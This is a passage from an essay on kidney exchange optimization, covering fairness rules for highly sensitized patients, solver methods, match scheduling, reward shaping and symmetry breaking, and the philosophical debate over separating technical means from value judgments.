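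A supporter of the separation claim can reply that the committee should add a tie-breaking rule to the specification. This is a good answer, and the methods above make it practical, but the committee then has to choose between leximin, Nash and the others on moral grounds, since they all achieve the same score. The engineers also have to be careful with techniques that are normally harmless. For example, they often speed up solvers by discarding some solutions because others are just as good. Demeulemeester and colleagues warn that this can remove optimal solutions a fair lottery needs. If only the discarded matches included a certain patient, that patient has no chance under any of the lottery rules.

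A tie-breaking lottery also can't help patients who appear in no best match. Farnadi and colleagues found that in pools of 70 pairs, accepting one transplant fewer than the maximum put 98–99% of all patients in at least one acceptable match.

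## Which fairness rules the solver can handle

Patients who appear in no match with the highest total can get a kidney only if the exchange accepts a lower total. A committee can ask for this by setting a minimum, such as kidneys for at least a fifth of the highly sensitized patients in the pool, or by making each transplant to a highly sensitized patient count for more. Dickerson and colleagues defined both rules in their 2014 paper on the price of fairness, and found that the minimum did not suit the software UNOS was using. In this case, optimization affected which goals a committee could choose.

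### How branch-and-price works

The UNOS software used *branch-and-price*, which combines the column generation described earlier with a search for whole cycles. To decide which missing cycles to add, it gives each pair $v$ a value $d_v$, roughly how much the total would rise if the pair could take part in one more cycle. A missing cycle can improve the result only if its weight is greater than the sum of its pairs' values. If the final solution uses half of a cycle, the software solves the problem once with that cycle forced in and once with it left out, and keeps the better result.

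Suppose every transplant counts as 1 and the software starts on the four-pair pool with only the swap between pairs 1 and 2, for a total of 2. Pair 2 might get a value of 2 and the other pairs 0. The loop through pairs 2, 3 and 4 provides three transplants, which exceeds the combined value of its pairs by $3 - 2 = 1$. The software therefore adds the loop and switches to it, which raises pair 2's value to 3. The same calculation for the swap now gives $2 - 3 = -1$, so the loop is the best match.

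Pricing is fast because the software can follow arrows from pair to pair and keep a running total, without having to list every cycle.

### A guarantee and a weight

The strict rule adds one line to the integer program. If $h(c)$ is the number of highly sensitized patients in cycle $c$, and $V_H$ is the set of all such patients in the pool, the line is

$$\sum_{c} h(c)\,x_c \ \ge\ \alpha\,|V_H|.$$

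The committee chooses the share $\alpha$, up to the largest share that any match can reach. At that maximum, the software considers only the matches that help as many highly sensitized patients as possible, and uses the total to choose among those matches.

This rule applies to the whole match, so the value of adding a cycle depends partly on how many highly sensitized patients the other cycles include. Dickerson and colleagues wrote that the solver would then have to solve another integer program each time it looked for a useful cycle, instead of running a quick search.

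They therefore proposed a second rule, which multiplies the weights of transplants to highly sensitized patients by $1+\beta$. FutureMatch adopted this rule a year later. Engineers can change the weights before the solver starts, so the solver needs no changes. The rule also had a precedent, since UNOS already gave these patients extra points.

The two rules can lead to different matches. Suppose a pool allows three:

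| Match | Highly sensitized patients | All patients | Score with extra weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | $10$ |
| B | 1 | 8 | $8+\beta$ |
| C | 2 | 7 | $7+2\beta$ |

A committee that requires at least one highly sensitized patient gets match B. With the weighted rule, the software picks A when $\beta$ is below 1.5 and C when $\beta$ is above 1.5. No value of $\beta$ produces B, so a committee that considers B the best compromise can't get it from a solver that accepts only weights.

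### What the strict rule costs

As a formula, the price of fairness is

$$\text{price of fairness} = \frac{\text{best total} - \text{total under the fairness rule}}{\text{best total}}.$$

If patient 1 is the only highly sensitized patient in the four-pair pool, the strict rule selects the swap instead of the loop, which results in one third fewer transplants.

In theory, the loss is much smaller in large pools. Dickerson and colleagues proved that in a large random pool without chains, and under realistic assumptions about blood types and sensitization, even the strictest version almost certainly reduces the total by at most 2/33, or about 6%. With the American mix of blood types, the limit is about 1.5%. Almost all highly sensitized patients in such a pool can get a kidney with a negligible reduction in the total. The exceptions are type O patients with type AB donors. Each displaces one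 other patient, but such pairs are rare.

The researchers then applied the strictest version to 73 UNOS match runs from October 2010 to August 2013:

| Loss | Average run | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the UNOS objective | 2.76% | 19.04% |
| Share of patients matched | 4.09% | 33.33% |
| Number of patients matched | 0.55 | 4 |

About half of the runs had no loss. Many committees would probably accept the average loss, but the worst run shows that the theorem guarantees little for a small pool with few arrows.

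The losses grew when the researchers included failure probabilities. With some very low and most very high, a few runs lost nearly 100% of their expected value. A made-up example shows why. Suppose a pair can swap with an easy-to-match pair, with a 90% chance of success for each transplant. It could instead swap with the pool's only highly sensitized patient, whose transplant has a 10% chance. The swaps are worth

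$$2 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 = 1.62 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.18.$$

If a rule guarantees highly sensitized patients any positive share of the expected transplants they could receive, the software must choose the second swap, which loses 89% of the value. Under the weighted rule, it would choose that swap only if $\beta$ were above 16. The weighted rule suited the solver and was also safer here, so computing time was not the only argument for it.

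### A rule that caps the price

McElfresh and Dickerson (2017) proved in *Balancing Lexicographic Fairness and a Utilitarian Objective with Application to Kidney Exchange* that both rules can greatly reduce the number of transplants in unusual pools. For example, an unpaired donor could either start a chain of 20 transplants, none for a highly sensitized patient, or give to one highly sensitized patient whose own donor matches nobody. Under the strict rule, the solver chooses the single transplant and loses 95% of the total. The weighted rule gives the same result if $\beta$ is above 19.

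The weighted rule limits the loss at lower values of $\beta$. It can raise a match's score by a factor of at most $1+\beta$, so it can reduce the total by at most a fraction $\beta/(1+\beta)$. That is a third when $\beta = 0.5$ and half when $\beta = 1$.

McElfresh and Dickerson proposed a hybrid rule that lets the committee cap the loss directly. Let $H$ be the benefit to highly sensitized patients, $L$ the benefit to everyone else, and $\Delta$ a number the committee chooses. A match scores

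$$\begin{cases} H+L-\Delta & \text{if } L-H > \Delta,\\ 2H & \text{if } |L-H| \le \Delta,\\ H+L+\Delta & \text{if } H-L > \Delta. \end{cases}$$

When the two groups' benefits are close, the score depends only on $H$, and $L$ breaks ties. When they are far apart, the score depends on their total. The score never differs from the total by more than $\Delta$, so the rule yields a total at most $2\Delta$ below the maximum.

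McElfresh and Dickerson tested the rules on 314 UNOS exchanges from 2010 to 2016. With $\Delta$ at 10% of the best total, the hybrid rule kept every loss within its 20% limit. But it sometimes left highly sensitized patients with nothing when success rates were low. The strict rule's worst losses grew steadily as transplants became less likely to succeed, even when it guaranteed highly sensitized patients only 10% of what they could have had.

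Suppose one match treats ten patients, none of them highly sensitized, and another treats nine, including three who are. With $\Delta = 1$, the formula gives the first a score of $10-1=9$ and the second $9-1=8$. The software chooses the first, and three highly sensitized patients miss out for one extra transplant. Raising $\Delta$ to 3, which permits a loss of up to six transplants, doesn't change the choice, because the scores are then 7 and 6. The rule gives priority to highly sensitized patients only when the two groups' benefits are already close.

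| Rule | The committee chooses | The rule guarantees | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | A minimum share $\alpha$ | Highly sensitized patients get that share | Almost the whole total is lost |
| Weighted | An extra weight $\beta$ | The loss is at most $\beta/(1+\beta)$ of the total | Highly sensitized patients get nothing |
| Hybrid | A threshold $\Delta$ | The loss is at most $2\Delta$ | Highly sensitized patients get nothing |

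### Have solvers caught up?

One can reply that computing time is a legitimate constraint, like a shortage of operating rooms. A rule helps nobody if the software can't apply it before the next match run, and better software may make the rule practical later.

This has largely happened for pools of today's size, and solvers could always handle the strict rule for small pools. Dickerson and colleagues ran it on real UNOS pools and on simulated ones with up to 500 pairs, but they were concerned about larger pools. Dickerson and colleagues later noted that UNOS had never had more than 258 patients in a run, while a mature national exchange might have 10,000.

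The pricing problem also looks less serious than the 2014 paper suggested. A solver can give the guarantee its own value, $\mu$, for how much the total would rise if the guarantee required one fewer highly sensitized patient. The price of a cycle becomes

$$w_c + \mu\,h(c) - \sum_{v \in c} d_v.$$

This is the old price plus a bonus of $\mu$ for each highly sensitized patient, and the same quick search can add the bonus as it follows the arrows. The solver in effect finds its own $\beta$ to meet the committee's guarantee. Other parts of the software would still need work. For example, the UNOS solver discarded options worse than the best match made only of swaps, and that match may not meet the guarantee.

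Some programmes already impose requirements on the whole match. Barkel and colleagues describe how Spain first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then keeps that number fixed while maximizing the number of separate cycles and chains, then the number of fallback options, and finally the total weight. Newer methods can handle more demanding rules, such as the group fairness rule of Zhang and colleagues, which constrains patients' chances across a whole lottery. Their algorithm proposes a set of chances that meets the rule, uses column generation to check whether any lottery can produce them, and repeats until it finds the best one.

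In their survey, Barkel and colleagues also tested 49 methods on 4,320 simulated pools modelled on British data, allowing each method an hour per pool. The best method solved all but 8 of the 2,160 pools in which every transplant counted equally. In the other 2,160 pools, where transplants had different weights, the best method solved 82%. Barkel and colleagues conclude that existing methods are probably sufficient for real exchanges today.

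A lack of programming expertise can still limit a committee's options. Some objectives and constraints work well only in the formulation that gives each cycle its own yes-or-no variable. According to the survey, this formulation is competitive only when solved with branch-and-price, which takes advanced programming skills. A small programme may therefore have fewer rules to choose from than a large one.

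A rule can also stay in use after the technical reason for choosing it is gone. Most exchanges give high weights to highly sensitized patients, according to *On Matching and Thickness in Heterogeneous Dynamic Markets* (2016). Outsiders may struggle to find out why a particular exchange does so, because large American exchanges do not consistently publish the details of their algorithms (van de Laar, de Heus and colleagues, *A Comprehensive Review of Strategies to Advance Kidney Exchange Programs*, 2026).

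### How often to match

An exchange also has to decide how often to run the software, which can change who gets a kidney even when the objective and the cycle cap stay the same. Suppose pairs 1 and 2 of the four-pair pool enrol on Monday, and pairs 3 and 4 on Thursday. An exchange that matches daily arranges the swap on Monday, so patients 1 and 2 get kidneys. An exchange that matches every Friday chooses the loop, so patients 2, 3 and 4 get kidneys. If pair 2 leaves on Wednesday for a faster exchange, the Friday run matches nobody.

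Practice has ranged from the British programme's three-month intervals to the twice-weekly runs at UNOS, which had started with monthly ones.

Waiting can increase the number of matches because it makes the pool *thicker*, meaning that more pairs are available at once and the software has more combinations to choose from. But *Kidney Exchange in Dynamic Sparse Heterogenous Pools* (2013) found that when only swaps were allowed, the number of matches didn't rise significantly until after a long wait. With three-way cycles, a short wait helped slightly, but a large gain still took a long time.

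Waiting can also lose matches, because patients may become too ill for surgery or find a kidney elsewhere. Barkel and colleagues describe simulations, based on two American exchanges, that included such departures. Frequent matching didn't reduce the share of patients who got transplants, while infrequent matching could drive away easy-to-match pairs. Waiting could help if an exchange could predict accurately who was about to leave, but without such predictions the research supports frequent matching.

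A pool can therefore become harder to match if the exchange is slow or if hospitals arrange the easy swaps themselves. *Foundations and principles of the Canadian living donor paired exchange program* suggests this as a possible reason for the British programme's slow start. By July 2008, 120 patients had registered but only 8 had received a transplant, and 46% of patients had a CPRA above 85.

When easy-to-match patients leave, their donors leave too. Some of those donors might have suited a highly sensitized patient, and extra weight can't help that patient if no suitable donor remains. A committee that sets $\beta$ but leaves the schedule to engineers therefore controls only part of what happens to highly sensitized patients.

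Time also raises a fairness question, since some patients can't wait for the next match run. In *Fair Matching in Dynamic Kidney Exchange*, Gao (2019) compared prioritizing highly sensitized patients with prioritizing those in the most urgent medical need. In a theoretical model with American data, the exchange lost about 9% fewer patients after ten rounds when urgent patients came first. The estimate depends on uncertain figures for how quickly patients deteriorate. To balance the two priorities, Gao proposed splitting each match run into four smaller runs, which existing branch-and-price solvers could handle.

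## When a technical choice is neutral

Engineers make many choices that affect nobody's chances, alongside the ones that decide who gets a kidney. An exact test can tell them apart.

### The test and its conditions

To state the earlier definition of a neutral choice exactly, let $p_i(t)$ be the probability that the software selects person $i$ when the engineers make choice $t$. Switching from $t$ to $t'$ is neutral if

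$$p_i(t) = p_i(t') \quad \text{for every person } i.$$

The test compares people's chances because, according to Demeulemeester and colleagues, decision-makers mostly care about these rather than the probabilities of particular solutions. It therefore counts two matches as the same if they treat the same patients, even through different cycles. This is a simplification, since a patient may well prefer one donor's kidney to another's. A stricter test would compare the chances of each result a patient cares about.

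Three conditions together guarantee that a technical choice is neutral:

1. The specification fixes every constraint and every estimate.
2. The solver finds a match with the highest possible score.
3. Either all the best matches select the same people, or the specification states how to choose among them, including the probabilities if it uses a lottery.

Under the first condition, any two teams of engineers have the same list of matches with the same scores. Under the second, both teams select a match from the same top-scoring group. The third then fixes each person's chance of being in the selected match, so nothing the teams do differently can affect it.

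The conditions are sufficient for neutrality but not necessary. In the four-pair pool, an engineer who estimates the failure probability at 0.20 and one who estimates it at 0.32 both get the loop, so their disagreement doesn't change the result, even though the specification left the estimate open. It might change the result in next week's pool. The conditions are useful because they guarantee neutrality in every pool.

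Demeulemeester and colleagues show that the third condition can be checked for $n$ people with $n+1$ runs of the solver, however many best matches there are. The first run finds one best match. Each later run takes one person and forces them in if the first match left them out, or out if it included them. If the top score is still achievable, whether that person is matched depends on how the exchange breaks ties.

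In the four-pair pool with every transplant counting as 1, the first run returns the loop through pairs 2, 3 and 4. Requiring a transplant for patient 1 lowers the total from three to two, and excluding patient 2, 3 or 4 also lowers it, so every exact solver selects the same three patients. If patient 1's transplant counts as 2, the swap between pairs 1 and 2 also scores three, and the check shows that patients 1, 3 and 4 could each be selected or left out, depending on which solution the solver returns.

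### Stopping just short of the best score

Earlier sections showed what happens when the first or third condition isn't met. The first isn't met when engineers choose a cycle cap or a failure estimate, and the third isn't met when a solver picks among ties. The best evidence on the second condition comes from electricity markets, where an operator decides each afternoon or evening which power stations will run the next day. This problem is also an integer program, and operators often have to accept a schedule that is slightly worse than the best one.

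Sioshansi, O'Neill and Oren studied this in *Economic Consequences of Alternative Solution Methods for Centralized Unit Commitment*, using data on 276 generators in New England. An older approximate method gave eleven schedules that cost at most 1.82% more than the cheapest possible one. Under each of them, between 109 and 141 generators earned a different surplus than they would have under the cheapest schedule.

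A modern solver came much closer but had the same problem. Before finding the best schedule, it found five others, the worst of which cost only 0.005% more. Two of the generators had submitted identical costs and operating limits. The best schedule treated them identically, and both ran at a loss of about \$91 per megawatt-hour. In each of the five earlier schedules, one ran at that loss while the other stayed off.

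These effects don't fade steadily as the solver gets closer to the optimum. In a fuller model of the same market, one schedule fell 0.13% short of the best total, and generators' surpluses differed from their optimal values by an average of \$0.04 per megawatt-hour. A later schedule fell only 0.001% short, yet the average difference was \$0.26. A small gap in the total limits the combined loss but not each generator's loss, because one generator's gain can cancel another's loss.

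Market operators can partly remedy this by topping up the revenue of any generator that would otherwise run at a loss. In the simpler model, these payments removed nearly all the differences. Eldridge, O'Neill and Hobbs point out in *Near-Optimal Scheduling in Day-Ahead Markets* that earlier studies had tried only one way of setting prices, so the instability may be less inevitable than people believed. A kidney exchange can't compensate patients this way. In the simulated pools of 70 pairs described earlier, almost every patient appeared in some match within one transplant of the maximum, so a solver allowed to stop one transplant short could select almost any patient.

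### Changes that affect nobody

Rewriting the program in an equivalent form, like replacing one exact solver with another, is neutral when only one match has the highest score. Rewriting can also make the program much faster to solve. The program in the first section gives each permitted cycle or chain its own switch. *Position-Indexed Formulations for Kidney Exchange* (Dickerson, 2016) avoids listing the chains by giving each arrow one switch for every place it could occupy in a chain. With 1,000 arrows and a limit of ten steps, that makes at most 10,000 switches, while there could be billions of possible chains. On real American and British data, the new models were often orders of magnitude faster than all existing solvers.

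The original and faster formulations describe the same matches and give them the same scores, so the best match stays the same. If several matches tie for best, however, the faster formulation may lead the solver to a different one. It is guaranteed to be neutral only if the specification determines which tied match to choose.

Multiplying every weight by the same positive number is also neutral. Suppose a swap has two transplants worth 5 each and a loop has three worth 3 each, so the swap scores 10 and the loop 9. Multiplying every weight by ten makes the scores 100 and 90, and the swap still wins. But adding the same number to every weight can change the winner. Adding 2 raises the swap to 14 and the loop to 15, because the loop has one more transplant.

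Even multiplying all the weights by the same number can change the result if the solver is allowed to stop early. A solver that may stop within half a point of the best score must return the swap when the swap scores 10 and the loop scores 9. Dividing the weights by ten reduces the scores to 1 and 0.9, so the solver can return the loop instead.

### Reward shaping

A similar result holds in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect rewards. At each step the program takes an action in its current state $s$, receives a reward and moves to a new state $s'$. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward. Later rewards usually count for less, because each step of delay multiplies their value by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1.

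A program can learn very slowly when rewards are rare, so engineers often add bonuses for progress, which is called reward shaping. This can go badly wrong. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a 1998 experiment that rewarded a program for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The program learned to ride in circles around the starting point. In Klassen's simplified version, the program loses 1 point for every step and earns a bonus of 3 for each step towards the goal. Stepping forward and back again then yields $(-1+3)-1=1$, so a program that repeats this forever collects more than the 100 points at the goal.

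Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of bonus that avoids this. Give each state a potential $\Phi(s)$, which can be any number, and add

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. The best policies then stay exactly the same. To see why, add up the discounted bonuses along any path $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$:

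$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big] + \gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\big] + \gamma^2\big[\gamma\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)\big] + \dots = -\Phi(s_0).$$

Each step adds a term that the next step subtracts. After $n$ steps only $\gamma^n\Phi(s_n)-\Phi(s_0)$ is left, and the first term shrinks to zero if $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. Every policy's expected total from $s_0$ therefore changes by the same amount, $-\Phi(s_0)$, and the policies keep their order. In the bicycle example, the step back now subtracts an extra 3 points, so going back and forth loses 2 points.

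The potentials in FutureMatch don't cancel out in this way, because they are meant to change the match. The penalty for a language model's divergence from its reference model doesn't cancel out either.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of bonus can change the best policy in some environment, so an engineer who uses one needs to know something more about the task. It is easy to make mistakes here. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a 2015 method for converting any bonus into a potential-based one. In 2022, other researchers showed that the conversion could still change the best policy.

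The theorem is about which policies are best, but a program that stops training early may not have found a best policy. Many learning programs estimate the future reward from each action in each state and correct these estimates with experience. Wiewiora (2011) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that adding the bonus has the same effect on learning as adding $\Phi(s)$ to the program's initial estimates. With enough experience, these initial estimates stop mattering, but before then they can affect what the program does.

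Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, show how large this effect can be. Their program had to cross a grid from one corner to the opposite one. They shifted the potential of every non-final state by a constant, which does not change which policy is best. In the version where only reaching the goal earned a reward, the program learned the best route within 250,000 steps when the constant suited its initial estimates. With the other constants they tried, it did not improve at all in that time.

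The experiment also shows why the potential of a final state has to be zero. When a task finishes, no later step subtracts the last potential. The same is true when engineers cut an attempt off after a fixed number of steps. In a version of the grid where each step lost a point, some runs got stuck heading for squares where an earlier attempt had been cut off, because the time limit, which looked like a minor technical detail, had made those squares worth reaching.

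### Symmetry breaking

One of the speed-ups that can spoil a fair lottery is symmetry breaking, which tells a solver to ignore mirror images of the solutions it keeps. Erașcu and Middeke (2026), in *Automatic Generation of Polynomial Symmetry Breaking Constraints*, give a very small example:

$$\min\ x+y \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+y \ge 1, \qquad x,y\in\{0,1\}.$$

Suppose at least one of two doctors must work tonight, with $x=1$ if the first works and $y=1$ if the second does. The best solutions are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Swapping the doctors turns one solution into the other, so the solver needs to consider only one of them.

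Erașcu and Middeke's method picks a formula $h(x,y)$, more or less at random, and adds the constraint $h(y,x)-h(x,y)\le 0$, which always leaves at least one best solution. The remaining solution is $(1,0)$ with $h=2x+y^2$, so the first doctor works, and $(0,1)$ with $h=x^3-3x$, so the second doctor works. The score is the same either way, but if the hospital keeps the first formula, the first doctor works every night.

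Katsirelos and Walsh (2010), in *Symmetries of Symmetry Breaking Constraints*, proved that if a constraint keeps at least one solution from each group of symmetric solutions, an engineer can transform it to keep any solution they like. Somebody could therefore favour a particular person without reducing the score, and anyone who checked only the score would find nothing wrong.

The technique is harmless when nobody minds which of several equivalent solutions the solver keeps. Erașcu and Middeke tested theirs on packing objects into identical bins, where swapping two bins affects no one. Two patients with the same blood type, priority and compatible donors may also be interchangeable to a solver, but each of them wants the kidney. Engineers could keep most of the speed and still be fair to such patients by solving the problem first and then randomly swapping interchangeable people in the result.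 This gives those patients equal chances, but it doesn't address tied matches that differ by more than such a swap.

Some shortcuts need no such repair. Demeulemeester and colleagues note that a rule is safe if every best solution satisfies it, since it then removes only worse solutions. Barkel and colleagues describe such a rule for kidney exchange, which deletes cycles and chains that can't appear in any best match.

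### Can the specification absorb every parameter?

A defender of the separation claim can accept all of this and propose moving any technical choice that turns out to affect people's chances into the specification. The committee would then also decide the cycle cap, the failure estimates and the tie-breaking lottery, and the engineers would keep only the choices that pass the test.

This is very good advice because it gives a committee a way to find hidden decisions and present them where patients can object. It also keeps the specification from growing needlessly, since engineers can handle faster formulations and rescaled weights.

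It is weaker as a defence of the claim, because if "specification" means whatever affects anyone's chances, everything left over is neutral by definition. If someone discovered that the order of names in a spreadsheet had been deciding who got kidneys, the defender could reply that the order had always been part of the specification. The same reply would be available for any other discovery, so none could count against the claim.

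The claim is empirical only if it includes who writes the specification and when. In a useful version, the people responsible for value judgments can write the whole specification before optimization begins and understand what they are choosing. This could be false, and the earlier evidence is mixed. A committee can understand a cycle cap and set it in advance, but it can't sensibly choose the extra weight for highly sensitized patients until engineers have estimated failure rates and simulated the results.

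Another difficulty is that a full specification would be long. For a kidney exchange, it would cover the limits on cycles and chains, the antibody thresholds that determine the arrows, the method for estimating failures, the attitude to risk, the fallback plans, the schedule, the tie-breaking rule and what to do if the solver runs out of time. Ten parameters with three settings each allow 59,049 combinations. The parameters also affect one another, so a committee can't safely settle them one at a time.

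Some rules are simple to state but take a lot of computation to follow. For example, Demeulemeester and colleagues know of no general way to give every best match the same chance of being chosen without counting all the best matches, which can be far harder than finding one. Ranked criteria like Spain's leave fewer ties, but Barkel and colleagues note that they often require the software to solve several hard problems in succession. If the software can't finish in time, the second condition fails, and a rule added to prevent arbitrary choices leads to another arbitrary choice.

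No list covers cases that its writers did not foresee. A rule written for patients with one donor each doesn't settle what to do when a patient brings two willing donors. The committee could add a clause that sends such cases back to it, which works if the exchange can wait a few days for an answer. A donated heart can't wait that long, so the software that allocates hearts needs a default for unforeseen cases, and whoever writes the default chooses for people whose situation the committee has never discussed.

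## The philosophical dispute over separating facts, means and values

The separation claim is a version of the broader idea that experts can supply facts and means while other people choose the ends. Philosophers and social scientists have argued about this idea for more than a century. Many who accept it also accept the *value-free ideal*, which holds that moral and political values should play no part in judging what the evidence supports.

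Critics of the division often run three theses together:

- Means have side effects that people care about. Raising a cycle cap from two to three adds transplants, but it also changes which patients get them.
- Estimates embody judgments about error. Anyone who estimates a failure probability has to decide how much evidence is enough and which mistakes would be worse.
- Goals are not fully formed before people examine the means. A committee may not know how much priority it wants to give highly sensitized patients until it sees what this costs everyone else.

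Each thesis could be true while the others are false, and each calls for a different response. A committee can add known side effects to the specification. It has more trouble with judgments about error, because they are built into the numbers it gets from experts. And if goals change as people learn about the means, even a very careful committee can't finish the specification in advance.

### Weber and Robbins on means and ends

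The German sociologist Max Weber defended the division when he and two colleagues took over a social science journal. In *Objectivity in Social Science and Social Policy*, Weber (1904) argued that an empirical science "cannot tell anyone what he should do", but he still gave science a large role in practical decisions. Scientists can work out whether a means will achieve an end, what else it will bring about, and what people will have to give up that they also value. They can also check whether a person's ideals are consistent.

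Evidence can show what an action will lead to, but not how much people ought to value the results. Choosing a policy requires both, so it can't be based on science alone.

The British economist Lionel Robbins made a similar distinction in *An Essay on the Nature & Significance of Economic Science* (1932). "The economist is not concerned with ends as such", he wrote, but with what limits people in attaining them. This view is now standard in economics. An economist who reprinted the passage in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2023) called the point almost trite to anyone well trained in the subject.

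These arguments limit what experts can prove, but they don't show that choosing a means is purely technical once the end is stated. Weber himself thought that people who treat conflicts over practical measures as purely technical are very often wrong, and that considerations "which assume already settled ends" can't resolve a problem of social policy. Robbins held that a decision has an economic aspect whenever attaining some ends means sacrificing others. A cycle cap involves such a sacrifice, because it gives up possible transplants to reduce the risk that somebody gives a kidney and their patient gets none. An engineer whose only instruction is to maximize transplants has to weigh that risk without guidance or ignore it.

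Hammersley (2017) argues that Weber's position was mostly sound and more sophisticated than critics generally recognize. That seems right about the 1904 essay. The thesis about side effects doesn't refute Weber's distinction between facts and values, and a committee can usefully apply the distinction by asking its engineers what each option would sacrifice among the other things the committee cares about.

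The American philosopher John Dewey argued that no single end can justify an act, because every act has several effects. In *Human Nature and Conduct* (Dewey, 1922), he compared someone who attends to only one desirable result to a person who holds a finger close enough to the eye to cover a distant mountain and thinks the finger is larger.

### How much evidence is enough?

The thesis about error goes further, because it challenges the idea that experts can supply value-free facts in the first place. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gave the classic argument for it. He set aside the familiar point that scientists' values influence which problems they study, since an opponent can reply that this choice comes before the science starts. His own argument concerns the science itself:

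1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job.
2. Evidence never makes a scientific hypothesis certain.
3. Scientists therefore have to decide when the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is a moral question.
5. So scientists make value judgments as part of their job.

Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*. Rudner compared the hypothesis that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. We should demand much more confidence about the drug, because a mistake could kill someone.

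A little algebra makes this exact. Let $p$ be the probability that the hypothesis is true, $a$ the cost of accepting it if it is false, and $r$ the cost of rejecting it if it is true. Accepting has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,a$ and rejecting has an expected cost of $p\,r$, so accepting is better when

$$p > \frac{a}{a+r}.$$

If releasing a toxic drug is 999 times as bad as holding back a safe one, the threshold is 99.9%. If selling bad buckles is only four times as bad as scrapping good ones, it is 80%. Evidence bears on $p$, but $a$ and $r$ depend on values. Following a convention doesn't avoid the need for value judgments. Statisticians often test hypotheses at a 5% significance level, which limits how often they reject a true hypothesis, but Rudner quoted a textbook's remark that there is "nothing sacred" about the usual levels.

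Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, accepted most of this reasoning but denied that scientists should accept or reject hypotheses at all. Suppose the evidence makes it 99% likely that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. A doctor who wants to vaccinate children might need 99.9%, while a vet who wants to vaccinate pet monkeys might need only 90%. If a scientist accepts the hypothesis for everybody, the doctor uses vaccine that is too risky for children. If the scientist rejects it for everybody by the doctor's standard, the vet throws away vaccine that is good enough for monkeys.

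Jeffrey concluded that scientists should report the probability and let each user combine it with their own *utilities*, numbers for how good or bad each result would be. The division of work is the same in failure-aware kidney matching, where engineers supply the probabilities and a committee supplies the weights.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 99% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 99%, so the same problem arises. Jeffrey answered that it is not a scientist's job to accept hypotheses, including hypotheses about probabilities. This is a reasonable answer, since a person can be fairly confident that it will rain without first accepting a hypothesis about their own confidence.

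But Jeffrey admitted that the view faces great and possibly fatal difficulties. It needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence supports hypotheses, and it doesn't match what scientists do, since physics textbooks state laws without attaching probabilities. He also noted that in the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's theory, choosing the formula that turns evidence into probabilities is a practical decision. Jeffrey's division therefore works best when everyone agrees on how to get from evidence to a number. Otherwise the same evidence can give different numbers, as when the early UNOS records gave a failure probability of 70% or 86% depending on which failures the researchers counted.

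### Judgments made along the way

Rudner's argument concerns a scientist's decision to accept a conclusion, but similar judgments can arise much earlier. In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Douglas recounts how philosophers tried to protect science from bias by separating the discovery of ideas from their justification. They accepted that values could influence where an idea came from, but held that only reason and evidence could justify it.

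In an article from 2000, Heather Douglas used studies of dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product, to show how hard it is to keep values out of justification. Pathologists counted the tumours on slides of liver tissue from rats exposed to dioxin. Over the years, several groups of experts got different counts from the same slides, partly because some slides were borderline. A pathologist who counts borderline growths as tumours makes it less likely that a dangerous chemical will escape regulation, but more likely that regulators will restrict a harmless one. The count affects every later estimate, including any probability that a scientist following Jeffrey's advice would report.

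Pathologists could label borderline slides as borderline, which would help in this case. But a long study involves hundreds of small decisions about what to record, which measurements to discard and which statistical model to use, and nobody can pass all of them on to a policymaker.

Douglas lets scientists use values to help decide whether the evidence is sufficient, which she calls an *indirect* role, but not in place of evidence, which she calls a *direct* role. By this standard, engineers may demand stronger evidence before relying on an unusually low failure rate, but they shouldn't set every patient's failure probability equal for the sake of fairness and then present the numbers as forecasts.

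The philosopher Gregor Betz defended the value-free ideal in 2013 by arguing that scientists can hedge. If the evidence doesn't establish how much harm a policy will cause, they can report a range, list what remains possible, or state what would follow under certain assumptions. They can weaken a claim this way until nobody could reasonably doubt it. Accepting the claim then carries no serious risk of error, so they don't need to judge how bad an error would be.

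This is good advice, but it only works if the hedged claim is still useful. Suppose engineers can say beyond reasonable doubt only that the failure rate in the four-pair pool is between 10% and 60%. That range includes the 1/3 threshold for choosing between the loop and the swap, so it doesn't settle who gets a kidney. Engineers who reported this honestly would return the decision to the committee. That respects the division of labour, but an exchange that runs its software twice a week can't hold a meeting about every uncertain number, so somebody has to choose a figure or a rule for choosing one.

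Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument was flawed but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers. Part of her case concerns the format in which advisers have to report their results. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for example, uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66% and "about as likely as not" for one between 33% and 66%. If the evidence supports a 60–70% probability that a city will flood, an adviser who has to choose one of these phrases risks either causing needless alarm or encouraging people to do too little. The adviser could give the full range instead, but only if the format allows it.

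Kidney software also requires uncertainty in a particular form. Suppose engineers think that the failure rate for every arrow in the four-pair pool is equally likely to be 20% or 48%. The average is 34%, and with that figure the software prefers the swap, worth 0.87 expected transplants, to the loop, worth 0.86. But averaging the results for the two possible rates gives

$$\text{swap: } 2 \times \frac{0.80^2+0.52^2}{2} \approx 0.91, \qquad \text{loop: } 3 \times \frac{0.80^3+0.52^3}{2} \approx 0.98.$$

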